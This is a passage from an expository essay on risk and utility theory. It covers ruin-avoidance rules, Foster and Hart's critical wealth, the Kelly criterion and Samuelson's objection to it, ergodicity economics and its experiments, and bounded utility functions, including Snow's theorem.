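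Passing the test is sufficient to keep the saver within her 1% limit, but not necessary. A bet with a 0.5% chance of wiping her out would leave her well within the limit if she never bet again. Under the test she must refuse it unless the prize is at least $14,900, because she has to leave room for later bets. The 1% example with gambles A and B showed that no utility function represents a cap on the probability of ruin. A utility function can represent the saver's choices only because she replaces the cap with a stricter rule, which she can follow without knowing what bets will come.

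She could also have replaced it with a second test, which Snow derives for people who scale their bets to their wealth. With ruin set at $1,000 and wealth measured in thousands of dollars, 1/wealth starts at 1/100 and reaches 1 at ruin. She accepts only bets that don't raise its expected value. By the same four steps, her chance of ruin stays at or below 1%. Her utility function is now −1/*w*, and on the 60% bet she accepts stakes of up to $20,000. Two savers with the same wealth and the same 1% limit can therefore disagree about a $15,000 stake. The exponential saver's maximum stays at $8,800 whether her wealth falls to $20,000 or rises to a million, while the other saver's is always a fifth of her wealth.

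Recomputing *a* from current wealth every morning, to get a fresh 1% limit, would be a mistake. The saver would then stake everything on a 99.01% chance of winning every time, and after 100 such bets her chance of having gone broke would be 63%. Snow proves more generally that if a rule always allows some risk of ruin and makes no assumptions about future bets, the chance of ruin it tolerates has to fall as wealth grows, at least in places. Someone who tolerated exactly 1% at every level of wealth would bear some risk today plus a 1% risk on whatever she had tomorrow, for a total of more than 1%.

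### Foster and Hart's critical wealth

A more demanding saver might want no chance of going bankrupt at all. Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, calculate for each gamble *g* the level of wealth below which accepting it becomes risky. The gambles they have in mind have a positive average and some chance of a loss. The critical wealth *R* is the solution of

E[log(1 + *g*/*R*)] = 0

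For a fair coin that pays $120 on heads and costs $100 on tails, the equation becomes (1 + 120/*R*)(1 − 100/*R*) = 1, which gives *R* = $600. At that wealth, a win multiplies her money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 5/6, so one of each returns her to where she began. At $200, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.5, and one of each leaves her with 80% of her money. At $1,000, one of each leaves her with 100.8%.

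Foster and Hart prove that an agent who rejects every gamble whose *R* exceeds her current wealth will not go bankrupt, whatever sequence of gambles she meets. The proof restricts the gambles, for instance by requiring them all to be scaled versions of finitely many basic ones. If she follows the rule, the logarithm of her wealth never has a downward drift. Wealth can approach zero only if its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, and there is no chance of that when the logarithm moves in limited steps with no downward drift.

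An agent with logarithmic utility has exactly the same threshold. She accepts *g* when E[log(*w* + *g*)] is at least log *w*, which is true when her wealth *w* is at least *R*. Foster and Hart call their measure objective because it depends only on the gamble, not on who is deciding. The $600 threshold is objective in this sense, but it doesn't follow that everyone with at least $600 should accept the coin. An agent with utility −1/*w* waits until she has $1,200, and she is also safe from bankruptcy. One with square-root utility accepts from $302.50, and if she keeps taking gambles that large relative to her wealth, her wealth almost surely dwindles to nothing. Logarithmic utility provides exactly the minimum caution needed to avoid bankruptcy. The guarantee against bankruptcy gives no reason to prefer that minimum to greater caution.

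The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because bankruptcy here means wealth shrinking towards zero. Suppose an agent always takes gambles right at her limit, so that each one multiplies her wealth by 1.2 or 5/6. The logarithm of her wealth is then a random walk with no drift, which eventually falls below any given level. Her wealth will therefore fall below $10 at some point, and the theorem guarantees only that it does not shrink towards zero. A saver who needs $10,000 to survive would have to apply the rule to her wealth above $10,000, which amounts to using the utility function log(*w* − $10,000).

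The rule is extremely strict in another respect. She must refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking everything she has, because *R* is always larger than the biggest possible loss, however improbable. Lexical priority for avoiding ruin also requires her to refuse these gambles. So does logarithmic utility, but only by giving zero wealth a utility of minus infinity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not allow. The rule therefore matches expected utility only for gambles that are sure to leave her something.

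*A critical look at the Aumann-Serrano and Foster-Hart measures of riskiness* (Chew and Sagi, 2022) shows that trading off a gamble's mean against its riskiness *R* violates expected utility. *R* is consistent with a utility function when used for yes-or-no decisions, but not when used to rank gambles.

### The Kelly criterion

While Foster and Hart ask which bets to refuse, Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how much to stake on a good one. His gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them, but noise makes some of the tips wrong. Kelly wanted to measure what the wire was worth to its owner. He decided against using von Neumann's utility theory because the answer would then depend on things outside the communication system.

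Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, but the gambler goes broke with probability one if he continues. Let him stake a fixed fraction *f* of his capital instead. Each win multiplies his capital by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. Over a long series about 60% of the bets win, so the logarithm of his capital grows per bet by

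*G* = 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*)

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which means 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.2. Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* shows that at a 20% stake his capital typically grows by about 2% a bet. At a 40% stake it typically shrinks a little, even though every bet is in his favour.

If our saver stakes 20% in each of ten rounds instead of everything, her average final wealth falls from $619,000 to $148,000, but her median rises from nothing to $122,000. She still has a 37% chance of ending with less than she started with.

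The size of the stake also explains why players typically lose with Peters's coin, which multiplies the amount bet by 1.5 or 0.6. A player who starts with $100 and bets everything on each of 100 flips ends with an average of about $13,000 and a median of 52 cents. Her chance of being ahead is 14%. More than half of that average comes from sequences with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 tries. The typical multiplier per flip is the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949. Fight Finance, a site for finance students, compares this coin with a more volatile one from the economist Paul Samuelson, which turns each dollar into $2.70 or 30 cents. Its average grows by 50% per flip, while the typical path loses 10%.

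The 1.5/0.6 coin is a good bet if the player stakes a small enough share of her wealth, although people often present it as a bad bet that looks good. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth on each flip and keeps the rest, heads multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One of each leaves her 1.25% richer, and after 1,000 flips she typically has about 500 times her starting money.

Kelly's gambler bets the fraction that maximises *G*, which also maximises the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet, as Bernoulli recommended. Kelly's reason was that logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He insisted that it had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to his money. When the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings, Kelly has him maximise his average winnings instead.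 Snow concludes that boundlessly greedy people could adopt the logarithm because they expect it to make them the most money in the end. Peters's ergodicity economics starts from the same growth rate, and *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* acknowledges that its central formula is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly proved that his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. He acknowledged, and Samuelson later argued for decades, that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler weighed being broke against having a fortune.

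Samuelson agreed in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted as Samuelson 2011) that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer if the sequence is long enough. He denied that this makes the strategy optimal for any finite number of bets, or even approximately optimal as the number grows. His counterexample was any utility function proportional to a power of wealth. With independent bets, expected utility after *N* rounds is then a product of *N* identical factors, one per round. The stake that maximises one factor also maximises the product, so the agent's best stake is the same for any number of rounds and doesn't approach Kelly's as the number grows.

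The table gives the best stake on the 60% bet for four utility functions.

| Utility of wealth | Best stake | Growth of the average, per bet | Typical growth, per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/*w* | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| log *w* | 20% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| √*w* | 38.5% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| *w* | 100% | 20% | Ruin |

After 1,000 bets, the Kelly bettor has about a 99.9% chance of being richer than the square-root agent. Yet if the square-root agent had also staked 20%, her expected utility would have been less than a hundredth of what her own strategy gave her. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rare sequences in which her larger stake pays off enormously. She values those sequences enough to accept ending up poorer almost every time. Samuelson accepted the same trade-off for himself in a later article, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted as Samuelson 2011). He conceded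 that the log maximiser would almost surely beat him, because his own bets followed his taste for risk.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly investing in practice but accepts that Samuelson's points are "theoretically correct". In his simulation, an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. Full Kelly betting multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 of 1,000 runs, but the worst run left only $18. Betting half the Kelly amount achieved that gain in only one run, but its worst result was $145, and investors kept at least half their money in 99% of runs, compared with 92% for full Kelly.

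The Kelly strategy's advantage can also take a long time to appear. On the 60% coin, a Kelly bettor needs roughly 1,000 tosses to have a 95% chance of leading someone who stakes 10%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* also finds long waits for business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, but much shorter ones when risk is low. Ziemba quotes Harry Markowitz's view that if one portfolio eventually overtakes another for good, it surely does better in the long run. Markowitz added that this doesn't oblige an investor with a finite life to choose it.

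Half Kelly is popular among professionals, and Ziemba notes that for some common kinds of investment it is exactly what an agent with utility −1/*w* would do. On the 60% coin the match is approximate, with the agent betting 10.1% of her wealth and half Kelly betting 10%. So an investor deciding between full and half Kelly, for the same bets over the same long run, is deciding between two utility functions. Full Kelly always has the higher long-run growth rate, but she already knows that, so the mathematics of growth can't settle her choice.

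### Whether Kelly betting assumes logarithmic utility

The same dispute resurfaced on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post by SimonM, opens by saying that Kelly is about repeated bets and not about logarithmic utility. The word "just" was a later concession. The post approvingly quotes the view that maximising expected log wealth follows from certain goals an investor may have and needs no assumption about utility. A long reply on the forum took the opposite side, arguing that nearly every argument for Kelly is either mistaken or tacitly assumes logarithmic utility.

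The reply is right that repetition alone gives someone who values money linearly no reason to bet Kelly. Baker began the discussion in *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?* convinced that such a person should bet Kelly when many bets lie ahead, since money kept now can earn more later. He tried to prove this by working backwards from the last bet and proved the opposite. On the last bet, she stakes everything because that gives the highest average wealth. Her expected final wealth is then a fixed multiple of whatever she brings to that bet, so she stakes everything on the second-to-last bet too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet.

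Making the game endless gives a reason not to stake everything, but it doesn't show that the Kelly stake of 20% is best. Someone who always stakes everything ends with nothing. If utility has a ceiling, the Kelly bettor can get as close to it as she likes, but so can someone who stakes 10%, or any other fraction with positive typical growth.

SimonM's side has two better arguments, neither of which assumes logarithmic utility. One is that Kelly betting maximises the typical result. Over many bets it comes close to maximising the median, and any other fixed percentile. But on a single toss of the 60% coin the median result is a win, so someone who wanted the highest median would stake everything, while an agent with logarithmic utility stakes 20% on each toss, whether there is one or a thousand. Maximising the median also violates independence, as the example with a 40% chance of death showed.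 This defence therefore replaces logarithmic utility with a rule that no utility function fits and that ignores anything in the worst 49% of cases.

The other argument is about competition. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved that no rival has more than an even chance of finishing ahead of a Kelly bettor if both players can first exchange their starting money for a fair lottery. Without the lottery this is false, because a rival can copy the Kelly bettor until the final toss and then stake 21% instead of 20%. He finishes slightly ahead if the toss comes up heads, which happens 60% of the time. Even with the lottery, the argument appeals only to people who want to beat someone. That is a legitimate preference about outcomes, and a utility function over both players' wealth can represent it, with utility 1 for finishing ahead and 0 for finishing behind. The competitive argument therefore doesn't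 depend on logarithmic utility, but it still fits within expected utility.

The forum reply ended by suggesting that our own utility is roughly logarithmic, because we find it crazy to stake everything on every favourable bet but find a Kelly bettor sensible. Our reaction to staking everything does count against valuing money linearly, but inferring logarithmic utility goes too far. Someone with utility −1/*w* also finds staking everything crazy, but for her a 20% stake is twice as large as she likes.

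People's bets with real money don't settle the question either. Lynn describes an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey in which 61 people with financial or quantitative training each received $25 and had half an hour to bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads, with winnings capped at $250. Only 21% reached the cap, and 28% went bust. Someone maximising expected log wealth would never have staked her last dollar. The players who went bust may have valued money in some other way, but it seems more likely that they hadn't worked out the consequences of their stakes, in which case their bets are poor evidence of any utility function.

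## Whether the same utility function holds when the bets change

Someone who only wants to avoid ruin can invest exactly like a person with a certain degree of risk aversion. When interest rates or her health change, she may start investing like someone more or less risk-averse. An economist who infers her utility function from her investments would conclude that her tastes had changed, although she still wants only to avoid ruin.

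### Living off savings

Suppose the saver retires and lives off her $100,000, and that ruin means falling to $10,000 while she is still alive. She divides her money between a bank account and a stock fund, and each year she spends a fixed share of whatever she has. Bayraktar and Young (2006), in *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints*, work out how she can make ruin as unlikely as possible. The answer depends on the interest rate *r*, the average return on stocks μ, their volatility σ (how widely returns vary), the share of wealth she spends *p*, and her annual death rate λ. Her best plan keeps a constant share of her wealth in stocks:

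share in stocks = (μ − *r*) / [(1 + *a*)σ²]

An investor with constant relative risk aversion holds the same share if her curvature number is 1 + *a*. When the saver spends more than the interest rate, *a* is the positive solution of

λ = *a*(*p* − *r*) − *am*/(1 + *a*), where *m* = (μ − *r*)²/(2σ²)

At wealth *w*, the lowest chance of ruin she can achieve is ($10,000/*w*)ᵃ. The first row of the table assumes 2% interest, a 6% stock return with 20% volatility, 5% spending and a 4% death rate (25 more years of life on average). Each later row changes one of these numbers. The last column shows the chance of winning she would need before staking everything on one double-or-nothing bet today.

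| Situation | Implied curvature | Share in stocks | Chance of ruin | Chance of doubling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.76 | 36% | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Spends 7% a year | 2.00 | 50% | 10% | 94.7% |
| Death rate of 8% | 4.17 | 24% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| Stocks return 8% | 3.39 | 44% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Volatility of 30% | 2.51 | 18% | 3.1% | 98.0% |
| Interest of 3% | 3.40 | 22% | 0.4% | 99.7% |

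An investor takes more risk if she spends more, because her savings will run down unless her stocks do well. She takes less risk if she is likely to die sooner, because her money doesn't have to last as long.

We can infer little from the curvature number about how bad an investor thinks poverty is. In *Correspondence between Lifetime Minimum Wealth and Utility of Consumption*, Bayraktar and Young (2006) consider an investor who faces a penalty that depends on the lowest wealth she ever reaches. They prove that the same investment plan is best for every such penalty, as long as the penalty never shrinks as that wealth falls. Someone who considers $10,000 a catastrophe and $20,000 a nuisance therefore invests just like someone who finds both equally terrible.

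Bayraktar and Young note that an observer couldn't distinguish the ruin-minimiser from someone who maximises expected utility from spending, with the matching curvature and a suitable discount rate. But the two would respond differently to a change in the market. If the stock return rose from 6% to 8%, the utility-maximiser, with curvature fixed at 2.76, would raise her stock holding to 54% and her spending to 5.6% of wealth. The ruin-minimiser would hold 44% in stocks and keep spending 5%.

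The match also requires spending to rise in a straight line with wealth. Suppose the saver spends $3,000 a year plus 1% of her wealth. By a theorem of Bayraktar and Young, the form of her implied utility function depends on the interest rate:

- **Above 1%**, it has a ceiling, and her risk aversion rises with her spending. At 2% interest, for example, $300,000 would cover her spending forever, so she sells stocks as she approaches that sum.
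- **At exactly 1%**, it is exponential, and she keeps a fixed dollar amount in stocks.
- **Below 1%**, it is a power function of spending plus a constant, and she buys more stocks as she gets richer.

A small change in interest rates can therefore alter the form of the function. If the investor spends a fixed dollar amount regardless of wealth, no utility function of this kind matches her investments.

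Unlike a utility function over spending, a utility function over whole lives passes the stability test. It assigns 0 to every life in which she goes broke before dying and 1 to every other life, so its expected value is her chance of avoiding ruin. This is Roy's step function applied to a lifetime, and it stays the same in every row of the table.

The function that changes is her *induced* utility, the value of having a certain amount of money now, given what she can do with it later. For wealth *w* above $10,000, it equals 1 − ($10,000/*w*)ᵃ, the chance that *w* will last her lifetime. That chance depends on markets and mortality, so a person with fixed goals can judge the same bet differently in different years.

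### Falling short of a target

In 2003 the economist Michael Stutzer studied investors who minimise the probability of underperforming, rather than the probability of bankruptcy. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) summarises his result as showing that doing so is equivalent, in the long run, to maximising expected utility with constant relative risk aversion.

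The implied curvature depends on the available investments, as we can see in a market with one stock fund and one safe asset. Suppose an investor picks a share θ to keep in stocks and sticks to it. Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, shows that her average growth rate over *T* years then has a normal distribution with mean *r* + (μ − *r*)θ − σ²θ²/2 and standard deviation σθ/√*T*. To minimise the chance of growing more slowly than a target *g*, she maximises the number of standard deviations between the mean and the target. For a target above the interest rate, the solution is

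θ = √(2(*g* − *r*))/σ

The return on stocks doesn't appear in this formula. With 2% interest, 20% volatility and a target of 2.5%, she puts half her money in stocks whether they return 6% or 8%. An economist would infer a curvature of 2 if the return is 6% and 3 if it is 8%. An investor whose curvature stayed at 2 would raise her stock holding from 50% to 75%.

A fixed function exists here too, at least for a fixed horizon. Over 25 years, a 2.5% growth rate turns $100,000 into about $187,000, so the investor's utility is 1 if she ends with at least that much and 0 otherwise. (If she could change her stock holding along the way, the same function would recommend bigger risks whenever she fell behind.)

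### Ergodicity economics

In ergodicity economics, Peters and his colleagues accept that the utility function can change. Their agents all maximise long-run growth, using whatever utility function achieves this under the circumstances.

Peters and Adamou explain how to find that function. They look for a transformation of wealth whose random changes have the same distribution at every level of wealth. The average change over time then equals the expected change, so maximising one maximises the other. If wealth moves continuously and *b*(*x*) is the size of its random swings at wealth *x*, the transformation must satisfy

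*u*′(*x*) = constant/*b*(*x*)

An extra dollar therefore has less utility where the swings are larger. If wealth swings by the same number of dollars at every level, utility is linear. If the swings are proportional to wealth, as with invested savings, utility is logarithmic. Swings proportional to the square root of wealth give the square-root utility that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728. If the swings shrink as wealth grows, the utility function curves upwards, and someone maximising growth appears to seek risk.

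Peters and Adamou consider it an advantage that their approach predicts the utility function from how wealth changes, instead of fitting it to people's choices. In an earlier version of their paper, they called wealth dynamics "strong determinants of risk preferences". In the version dated September 2026, they more cautiously suggest, as a testable hypothesis, that dynamics predict those preferences.

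Many ordinary situations have no such function. In addition to meeting the condition on swings, a situation must have average growth proportional to wealth whenever its swings are. Someone who invests her savings and also earns a fixed salary meets the first condition but not the second. In a similar challenge, Toda asks how ergodicity economics would advise a person who earns, spends and invests over three periods of life. Expected utility theory can handle that problem given the person's utility function, income and investment returns.

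The linear case also gives no protection against ruin. Suppose someone repeatedly offers the saver an even-money bet of $10,000 with a 51% chance of winning. Her wealth grows by $200 a bet on average, so the bet is acceptable under the growth rule. If she starts with $100,000 and bets for as long as she can, she has a 67% chance of eventually going broke. The additive model leaves out this risk because it lets wealth fall below zero and recover. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* observes that zero wealth is a special state under multiplicative repetition, but for the saver it is also special under additive repetition. This bet would fail the exponential test that limited her lifetime risk of ruin to 1%.

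Doctor and colleagues make the opposite objection to the growth rule, that it is too cautious when bets multiply wealth. In their example, a person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise reduces it to an amount so close to zero that A still has the higher average growth rate. Under B she has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, while under A she is certain to end with less than a cent. A defender of the growth rule can reply that three rounds aren't the long run. But an agent with logarithmic utility would choose A even for a single round, so the example is at least as strong an objection to the claim that logarithmic utility describes anyone's values.

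### The Copenhagen experiment

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested whether people adapt their risk-taking to the way their wealth changes. The 18 participants took part on two days, starting each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). They first learned how each of nine abstract images affected their money. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied their wealth by a factor between roughly a half and two.

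Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each a coin toss between two images. They didn't see the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their money.

Meder and colleagues estimated the curvature of each participant's utility function from their choices on each day. The most likely value was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, close to the 0 and 1 that the growth rule predicts. Participants' curvature increased by 1.00 on average (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17). The evidence is weaker in the 25 choices a day where linear and logarithmic utility clearly favoured different options. Participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but they took it 49% of the time on the additive day, when growth-maximisers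 should mostly have avoided it.

Doctor and colleagues, commenting on a preliminary version, objected that the analysis treated every choice as if its outcome were paid separately. Participants received only a final sum, which depended on ten unknown gambles. That sum is harder to predict when the gambles are multiplicative, and many people become more cautious when they don't know the odds. Doctor and colleagues argue that this could explain the difference between the two days without any change in utility.

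Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, addressed some of these objections with a larger experiment in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They preregistered their design and analyses. Participants could see their wealth throughout, and each of their 160 choices per session changed it immediately. All 58 participants whose data they analysed were more risk-averse in the multiplicative session. People who were relatively cautious in one session tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. The growth rule does not account for such lasting personal differences. Skjold and colleagues also cite *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022). That study found greater caution under multiplicative dynamics only when people had to decide quickly.

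It now seems clear that people choose differently in the additive and multiplicative sessions, but less clear that they do so to maximise growth. Meder and colleagues spaced the nine additive outcomes evenly in kroner and the nine multiplicative outcomes evenly on a logarithmic scale. A participant could therefore remember the images in order from worst to best, number them one to nine, and choose the gamble with the higher total. She would appear to have linear utility in the additive session and logarithmic utility in the multiplicative one without knowing anything about growth. Skjold and colleagues used less regular spacing, but the same shortcut would still produce choices close to those of the growth rule. They ruled out several habits of repeating earlier choices, but those are a different kind of shortcut.

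### Fixed utility over final wealth

Economists' general answer to findings like these is that a person may have one fixed utility function over her final wealth or lifetime consumption, in which case her attitude to any single bet depends on what else will happen to her money. This is true of the retired saver and the investor with a target. It may also be true of the Copenhagen participants, depending on what they knew and what they counted as their wealth.

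Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility over her payment plus about 5,700 kroner of other money. If she takes the nine other gambles into account, her curvature for a single gamble is about 0.15 on the additive day and 0.4 on the multiplicative day. It is higher on the multiplicative day because the other gambles might multiply her winnings into a sum that is large compared with her other money, where her utility curves more noticeably. One fixed function therefore produces a shift in the same direction as the one Meder and colleagues measured, but only about a quarter as large.

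The payment rules could account for the whole shift. Meder and colleagues limited each day's payment to between 0 and 2,000 kroner. Suppose they cut any larger winnings to 2,000, and a participant knew this and valued every krone equally. On the additive day, her 1,000 kroner would be midway between the limits, so her curvature for a single gamble would be about 0. On the multiplicative day it would be about 1, because large gains would often push her past 2,000 kroner and she wouldn't receive the excess.

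That explanation requires participants to have known about the limit, and they may not have, because the instructions that Meder and colleagues quote said they could keep any money they accumulated. The explanation also requires them to have done a difficult calculation while lying in a brain scanner without pen or paper. The calculation shows that the measured curvatures are compatible with a fixed utility function, but it is doubtful that participants reasoned this way.

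The growth rule is a clearer case, because no fixed utility function over final wealth can reproduce it. The player described earlier has $30 and can win $15 or lose $11 on a fair coin. Under the growth rule, she accepts the bet if she regards it as adding or subtracting dollars. She rejects it if she regards it as multiplying her wealth by 1.5 or 0.63, because one win and one loss together would leave her with 95% of her money. If this is the last bet she will ever make, her final wealth is $45 or $19 in both cases, so any utility function over final wealth must give the bet the same expected utility in both.

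Ford and Kay hold that growth-optimal rules are always incompatible with expected utility theory. In their *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) read Ford and Kay as claiming that the two theories are equivalent, and answer that experiments can tell them apart. The growth rule can agree with a single utility function for one kind of bet but not across different kinds, so Ford and Kay are right about the rule as a whole. Hulme and colleagues are also right that the theories make different predictions, provided that expected utility theory means one fixed function per person.

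Samuelson's argument about power functions suggests that a long horizon does not reconcile the theories, because it does not make everyone behave logarithmically. Eden and colleagues extend the argument to more general growth processes. They show that an investor with constant relative risk aversion and a distant horizon chooses the same portfolio as a Kelly bettor with the wrong probabilities. Those probabilities are too pessimistic if the investor's relative risk aversion is above 1 and too optimistic if it is below 1. On the 60% coin, for example, an agent with utility −1/*w* stakes 10.1% of her wealth, about what a Kelly bettor would stake if the coin came up heads 55% of the time.

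Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, tries to identify the axioms that a growth-maximiser obeys. Four of them resemble the usual axioms of expected utility and do not specify the utility function. A fifth determines the function by requiring her to prefer whichever process has the faster long-run growth in suitably transformed wealth. On this account, growth-maximisers are expected utility maximisers who are not free to choose their own utility function.

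The axioms conflict, however. Lawson mixes two processes by combining them in a portfolio, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern choose between them at random. Suppose three accounts grow at 3%, 2% and 1% a year. Lawson's version of continuity requires some portfolio of the first and third accounts to be worse than the second. But any portfolio with even a cent in the 3% account eventually grows at close to 3%, so a growth-maximiser prefers every such portfolio to the 2% account. Lawson also only sketches the main proof.

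Lawson's appendix raises a problem for the economists' answer as well. It cites a 1969 paper by Jan Mossin, who showed that a person's preferences over lifetime outcomes can obey all the axioms while her induced preferences over money violate independence. This can happen when she must make a decision before learning a gamble's result.

Suppose the saver must sign a lease today on either a large flat or a small one. Option A gives her a secure income, which suits the large flat, and option B gives her a risky one, which suits the small flat. Each option has an expected utility of 10 with the right flat and 8 with the wrong one, so she is indifferent between A and B. If a coin toss will decide between A and B after she has signed, her expected utility is 9 whichever flat she takes. Independence requires her to like the coin toss as much as A or B, but she likes it less. If the toss came before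 the signing, she could choose the right flat for either outcome, and the violation would disappear.

A person whose choices about money seem to violate independence may still have a fixed utility function over the life she can lead with it, if she has to make other decisions, such as whether to sign a lease, before she learns the results of her gambles. Testing this would require finding out which decisions she makes before then. Such decisions can't justify the growth rule on the player's last bet, because she has none left to make.

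## Bounding utility above, below or on both sides

A fixed utility function can make an agent reckless or unable to accept any risk, depending on whether the function is bounded above, below, on both sides or not at all. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then tested this with a game that has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the two Earths must never interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. Cowen objected that someone who kept playing would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that they might instead end up with something enormously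 valuable.

Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so an agent whose utility equals the number of Earths accepts every time. After ten rounds the expected number is about 22% higher, but all of it comes from a 0.12% chance of having 1,024 Earths.

### Where a ceiling brings caution

Suppose instead that the agent's utility function is *u*(*w*) = *w*/(*w* + 1), which has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. She accepts a double-or-nothing offer if her chance of winning is above

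(2*w* + 1)/(2*w* + 2)

Her answer to Cowen depends on how close the present Earth is to the ceiling. If one Earth counts as *w* = 1, which is halfway to the ceiling, she needs a 75% chance of winning and declines. If it counts as 0.01, she needs only about 50.5% and accepts. She accepts again at 0.02 and stops at 0.04. If one Earth counts as 0.00001, she would play eleven rounds before stopping, and the chance that anything survives them is 0.06%.

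This utility function is almost a straight line far below its ceiling, so it makes an agent cautious only as she gets near the ceiling. A ceiling may therefore do little to make someone cautious if she thinks the future could hold vastly more value than the present.

A ceiling on utility limits the chance of ruin that any prize, however large, can make up for. A floor ensures that a small enough chance of ruin is worth taking for some prizes. The table shows which risks four agents would take for a large enough prize, if the present Earth counts as *w* = 1.

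| Utility | Floor | Ceiling | Acceptable chance of losing everything | Acceptable chance of losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 0 | None | Any below 100% | Any below 100% |
| log *w* | None | None | None | Any below 100% |
| −1/*w* | None | 0 | None | Below 1% |
| *w*/(*w* + 1) | 0 | 1 | Below 50% | Below 50.5% |

### Snow's theorem

The saver's lifetime chance of ruin stayed at or below 1% under both the exponential function and −1/*w*. Snow proved that any increasing utility function can limit the chance of ruin if it is bounded above and finite at the wealth level that counts as ruin. Kenneth Arrow had argued that utility must also be bounded below, but Snow's result does not require this.

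The proof works like the one for the exponential function. We can rescale the utility function so that ruin has utility 0 and the ceiling is 1. If the saver accepts only bets that don't lower her expected utility, her current utility is a lower bound on her chance of survival. With *w*/(*w* + $10,000), her $100,000 has a utility of 0.909, so her chance of ever going broke is at most 9.1%. Replacing the $10,000 in the formula with $1,010 lowers this bound to 1%.

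If utility has no upper bound, no probability of ruin below 100% is too high to accept for a large enough prize. For example, if ruin means falling to $10,000, a saver with logarithmic utility would accept a 90% chance of ruin for a 10% chance of $100 trillion, and a 99% chance of ruin for some larger prize. Snow points out that a maximum attainable wealth can serve as a ceiling on utility, but the resulting limit on the risk of ruin may be very weak. In ten rounds of Cowen's game, nobody can have more than 1,024 Earths, which only ensures that an agent with linear utility keeps at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of survival.

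The theorem gives people a reason to adopt a ceiling even if they don't think value has one, but it doesn't determine which function to adopt, since many different functions give the same limit. Snow suggests choosing among them by considering smaller setbacks. On the rescaled function *U*, the chance of ever falling from wealth *s* to a lower level *d* is at most (1 − *U*(*s*))/(1 − *U*(*d*)). With the saver's exponential function, her chance of ever falling $10,000 below her present wealth is at most 63%, however rich she is. With −1/*w*, her chance of ever losing half her wealth is at most 50%. She can choose the function whose pattern she prefers, but that preference is no longer only about ruin.

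### Utility without a floor

Logarithmic utility is minus infinity at zero, as are utility functions with curvature above 1, so an agent with such a function declines Cowen's game at any odds short of certainty. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considers a society that could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If the society had such a utility function, it would pay however unlikely the impact was, even if the probability were 10 to the power of minus one million. Nordhaus observes that real societies tolerate a tiny probability of zero consumption when preventing it would be ruinously expensive, and suggests treating that outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad.

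One might hope to avoid the problem by assuming that consumption never reaches exactly zero. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this is not enough. Suppose an agent consumes 1 unit today and an uncertain amount *C* in the future. Weitzman asked how much consumption she would give up today, per unit, for a small guaranteed addition to *C*. If her utility has constant relative risk aversion with curvature *k*, the answer is

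β × E[1/*C*ᵏ]

where β is the weight she gives to future utility. This price is finite if the logarithm of *C* has a normal distribution with a known spread. In practice she has to estimate the spread from limited data. Once she allows for her uncertainty about it, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme outcomes much more probability.

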